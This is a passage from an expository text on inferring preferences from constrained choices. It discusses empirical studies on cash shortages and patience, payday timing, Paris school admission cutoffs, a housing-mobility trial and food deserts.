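The results fit the last row. An extra $100 from sources the household had little control over, such as rent from tenants, lowered the exchange rate by 0.41. A misfortune raised it by 0.28. The rate also fell in weeks when households saved more.

These estimates compare each household with itself in other weeks, so a lasting difference in patience can't explain them. The inference still requires that windfalls and misfortunes change how much cash a household has without changing how much it cares about the future. Earnings from work had no clear effect, while income outside the household's control had the largest effect. Dean and Sautmann argue that this is evidence against a different explanation, in which some households became less patient for other reasons and then earned less and spent more. If that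 were so, the link should be strongest for the income that people control most.

The effects are small compared with the average exchange rate of 4.7. Receiving $100, more than three times the median household's weekly income, would lower the rate only to about 4.3. Cash shortages explain some of the variation from week to week, but the study can't show how much of the high average they explain. If the average reflected only impatience, people would care about the next week only a fifth as much as the current one. But some people may have doubted that the surveyors would return with the money, and 238 household heads took the early payment every time, perhaps without thinking much about the question. Dean and Sautmann list five other studies that found a link between people's finances and their measured patience, and three that did not.

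The experiment also cannot recover any one household's discount factor unless the researchers know how much an extra franc is worth to that household each week. The average would be easier to interpret if nobody could borrow or save, because good and bad weeks would then cancel out over time, leaving the discount factor. But the result for savings rules out this case.

### Before and after payday

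In *Poverty and Economic Decision-Making*, Carvalho, Meier and Wang (2016) surveyed Americans with household incomes of at most $40,000, randomly assigning each person to answer shortly before or shortly after payday. The two groups should therefore have had the same mix of tastes, apart from chance differences, but different amounts of cash. In the study that measured patience, the median bank balance was about $500 among those surveyed before payday and $730 among those surveyed after.

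About 1,060 people divided $500 between an earlier and a later payment, with interest on the later one. The researchers varied whether the earlier payment came that day or four weeks later. People surveyed before payday put about $5 more into the earlier payment when it came that day than when it came four weeks later. People surveyed after payday put about $5 less into it, so the groups differed by $10.60. This difference does not necessarily mean that being short of money weakens self-control.

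The same people also chose between completing a short survey soon and a 30-minute survey a month later. Having little in the bank makes money today more useful, but it doesn't make a survey harder to fill in. If a shortage of cash weakened self-control, people surveyed before payday should have been more inclined to put off the survey as well.

Both groups were more willing to postpone the work, and so do more of it, when the earlier deadline was five days away instead of 90. The nearer deadline raised their monthly discount rate by about 9 percentage points. This rise was an estimated 3 points smaller before payday, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 8 points smaller to 2 points larger, so a large effect on self-control is unlikely.

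Carvalho and colleagues conclude that the difference in the money task probably came from a shortage of cash. This conclusion assumes that patience about money and patience about work reflect the same underlying taste, and they warn that the two may differ. Comparing people with and without a credit card gives the conclusion weaker support. The before-payday effect was clear among people without a card, and half as large and not statistically significant among people with one. However, the difference between the groups was not significant. About 30 per cent of the people assigned to answer before payday started the survey after it, which probably made the measured effects too small.

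The shortage was brief, and people knew when it would end. Carvalho and colleagues leave open whether years of poverty would have the same effect.

In a later experiment, reported in *Patience Across Payday*, Dykstra (2024) offered 1,229 people the chance to commit to being patient. Those who decided eight days before payday were 34 per cent more likely to accept than those who decided the day after it. A shortage of cash makes early money more valuable, so it doesn't obviously explain why people would commit to waiting. Dykstra takes the result as evidence that people's psychological state at the time affects such decisions. People who are short of money may want it sooner but also want to stop themselves from taking it early.

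### Using admission cutoffs to find each student's options

School admissions sometimes leave a record of what each person could have chosen. *Beyond Truth-Telling* (Fack, Grenet and He, 2019) studied 1,590 students who applied to the 11 academic high schools in southern Paris in 2013. Each student listed up to eight schools. The admission system in effect went through the students in order of priority and gave each the first school on her list that still had a place. Priority depended on grades, with a large bonus for students from low-income families.

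Each full school has a *cutoff*, the lowest priority among the students it admitted. Let $e_i$ be student $i$'s priority and $P_s$ the cutoff of school $s$, which is zero if the school has places left. Her feasible set is then

$$A_i=\{s:\ e_i\ge P_s\}$$

If she attends her favourite school in this set, the softmax rule from the first section applies, with the denominator summed over $A_i$. The learner needs data only on where she went and which schools she could have entered, not on her list.

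The usual alternative assumes that students prefer every school they listed to every school they left out. But a student with low grades may leave out a school she loves because she expects it to reject her. The Paris lists contain signs of this. Almost all students whose priority was above the cutoff of one of the four most selective schools listed that school, but the share who listed it fell quickly as priority dropped below the cutoff. This pattern remained after the researchers accounted for distance and for scores in a separate national exam.

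The table compares the two methods' estimates for four of the schools. Each estimate is the number of extra kilometres a typical student would travel to attend that school instead of School 1, whose students had the lowest average scores.

| School | Students who listed it | Estimate from lists at face value | Estimate from feasible sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| School 11, the most selective | 80% | 5.35 | 7.28 |
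| School 10 | 92% | 7.84 | 7.25 |
| School 8 | 39% | 1.59 | 4.46 |
| School 5 | 83% | 5.13 | 4.16 |

Taken at face value, the lists make School 11 look much less attractive than School 10 and hardly better than School 5. With feasible sets, Schools 10 and 11 are about equally attractive, and both are much more attractive than School 5. If a student left out School 11 because she couldn't get in, the face-value method treats her as someone who disliked it.

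Using the wrong options also makes choices look more random. The estimate of $\lambda$, the randomness parameter in the softmax, was 3.09 with the wrong options, compared with 1.33 for the method that uses feasible sets. The schools' features can't explain some choices when the options are wrong, so the model attributes more of them to unexplained influences.

The feasible-set estimates predicted behaviour better than the face-value estimates. On average, they predicted the school where a student got a place 38 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the face-value estimates. They also gave a higher average probability to the observed order of students' first two choices, 62 per cent compared with 55 per cent. Predicting that order was a demanding test for the feasible-set method, which had not used the students' lists.

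Nobody knows the true tastes of Parisian students, so Fack and colleagues also simulated 500 students who could list four of six schools. One small school had a true value of 1.00 relative to the first school. The face-value method estimated it at −2.08 on average, and the feasible-set method at 1.05. But the feasible-set estimates varied about four times as much between runs, because the method discards the information in the lists.

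The method assumes that almost every student gets her favourite feasible school. Fack and colleagues show that this is likely in a large system where students can roughly predict the cutoffs. Students make mistakes in their lists, but studies of other admission systems suggest that most of these mistakes don't change which school a student gets.

The other premise is harder to defend. It is that, among students with the same recorded characteristics, the schools open to a student are unrelated to her unrecorded tastes. This fails if students who especially want to attend School 11 work harder for the grades it requires. The students who could enter School 11 would then be unusually keen on it, and the method would overstate how much other students want to attend.

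Able students may want different schools from other students, and they also have more schools open to them. The national exam helps separate these two differences. It doesn't affect priority, so the researchers can compare students with similar exam scores but different grades, and therefore different options. The low-income bonus puts the 15 per cent of students who receive it well above the cutoffs whatever their grades. The researchers can therefore see what low-income students with low grades choose when selective schools are open to them, though students from richer families with similar grades may want different schools.

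### Why random assignment makes tastes alike

A lottery avoids the problem of keen people finding their own way to an option. Suppose a council gives cars to randomly selected commuters who have none. Let $d_i$ be the share of mornings on which person $i$ would drive if she had a car, and let $Z_i$ be 1 if she wins one and 0 if she doesn't. Since the draw has nothing to do with her tastes,

$$\mathbb{E}[d_i\mid Z_i=1]=\mathbb{E}[d_i\mid Z_i=0]$$

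The council can measure the left side by watching the winners, and the right side is what it wants to know about everyone else. The argument assumes only that the two groups contain the same mix of tastes. It doesn't require the softmax rule, or that everybody has the same tastes. Small groups can still differ by chance.

In the last section's example of keen drivers, owners drove on 80 per cent of mornings, but people without cars would have driven on only 58 per cent if they had owned one. If some of the people without cars won one in a lottery, they would drive on about 58 per cent of mornings, so the council would get the right answer.

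Peter Bergman, Raj Chetty and colleagues used this idea in Creating Moves to Opportunity, a trial in the Seattle area. Low-income families with housing vouchers tend to live in neighbourhoods where children from poor families have not done well later in life. They may prefer these neighbourhoods, perhaps because relatives live nearby, or something may stop them from moving. The researchers randomly chose which families would receive help with moving, including information, money, and help finding a home and dealing with landlords. Families who received this help moved to neighbourhoods with better prospects much more often than the others. The two groups had the same tastes on average, so a difference in taste can't explain the result. Many families in the comparison group must have been kept out of the neighbourhoods with better prospects by obstacles that the help would have removed.

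The inference holds only if the help changed what families could do, not what they wanted. A family that learns about a good school nearby has discovered an option it had overlooked, like the shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts. But if an adviser persuaded a family to care more about schools, we would mistake a change in what it wanted for the removal of an obstacle. The trial also can't show which part of the help mattered, because it compared the whole package with no help.

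Families can turn help down, so researchers have to compare everyone who received the offer with everyone who did not. Comparing only those who used it would reintroduce selection. Suppose the council offers cars to people without them. A fifth of these people are keen drivers, who all accept, but only half of the others do. Those who accept would drive on 63 per cent of mornings, and those who decline would have driven on 50 per cent. Applying the 63 per cent figure to everybody would again overstate how much people want to drive.

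### When access explains little

Food is the clearest counterexample to the idea that poor people behave differently mainly because they lack options. In the United States, low-income households buy less healthy groceries than high-income households do. A popular explanation is that many low-income households live in "food deserts", areas without a good supermarket. If that explanation is right, poor and rich households might have similar tastes, and opening supermarkets would remove much of the difference.

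Hunt Allcott, Rebecca Diamond and colleagues tested this explanation by following households when a supermarket opened nearby, or when they moved to an area where people bought healthier food. The households' purchases changed little. The researchers also estimated that giving low-income households the same products at the same prices as high-income households would remove only a small part of the difference in how healthy their groceries were.

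A second calculation divides a difference between groups into two parts. For commuters, the part due to access is how much people without cars would drive if they had one. The part due to tastes is the gap that would remain between them and car owners. In the lottery example, access accounts for 58 of the 80 percentage points between the groups and tastes for the other 22. If people without cars instead valued driving at −2, they would drive on only 12 per cent of mornings with a car, so access would account for 12 points and tastes for 68. In that case, a learner that assigned them the owners' tastes would be badly wrong, and a council would waste most of its money by buying them cars.

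The remaining difference in diets may not all be taste in the sense used here. Two households with the same shops and prices can still differ in income, time to cook and kitchen equipment. A poor family may also avoid unfamiliar vegetables because it can't afford to throw them away if the children refuse them. A learner that equalised only the shops would count these limits as tastes. Some real differences in taste may also have developed because people grew used to what they could afford.

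Even so, the study is a reason not to assume that a particular missing option explains a difference in behaviour. The housing and food studies each looked at an obstacle that plausibly held poor households back. Removing the obstacle changed behaviour a great deal in the housing study and very little in the food study, and researchers could not have predicted which result to expect from addresses or purchases alone.

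### From a group's average to one person's reward

A randomised trial measures how options affect a group, but it shows much less about any one member. Suppose 60 per cent of families that receive help move to a better neighbourhood, and 20 per cent of families without help do. If help never discourages any family from moving, 20 per cent would move either way, 40 per cent would move only with help, and 40 per cent would stay either way. A third of the families that moved with help would therefore have moved without it, but their records don't show which ones. If help does discourage some families, the share that would move only with help could be between 40 and 60 per cent.

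The family's choice is still some evidence of its own reward. If it moved when it could have stayed, it probably preferred the new neighbourhood. A Parisian student with three feasible schools probably preferred the one she attended to the other two, but her place there doesn't show how she ranked the schools that were closed to her.

Researchers can learn more about one person by changing her options and watching what she does, but they may need a long record. Suppose a council lends a commuter a car for 20 working days and she drives on 14 of them. The best estimate of how much more she values driving than the bus is 0.85, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.11 to 1.80, so she may slightly prefer the bus. A longer loan would narrow the interval, although her taste for driving might change as she got used to the car.
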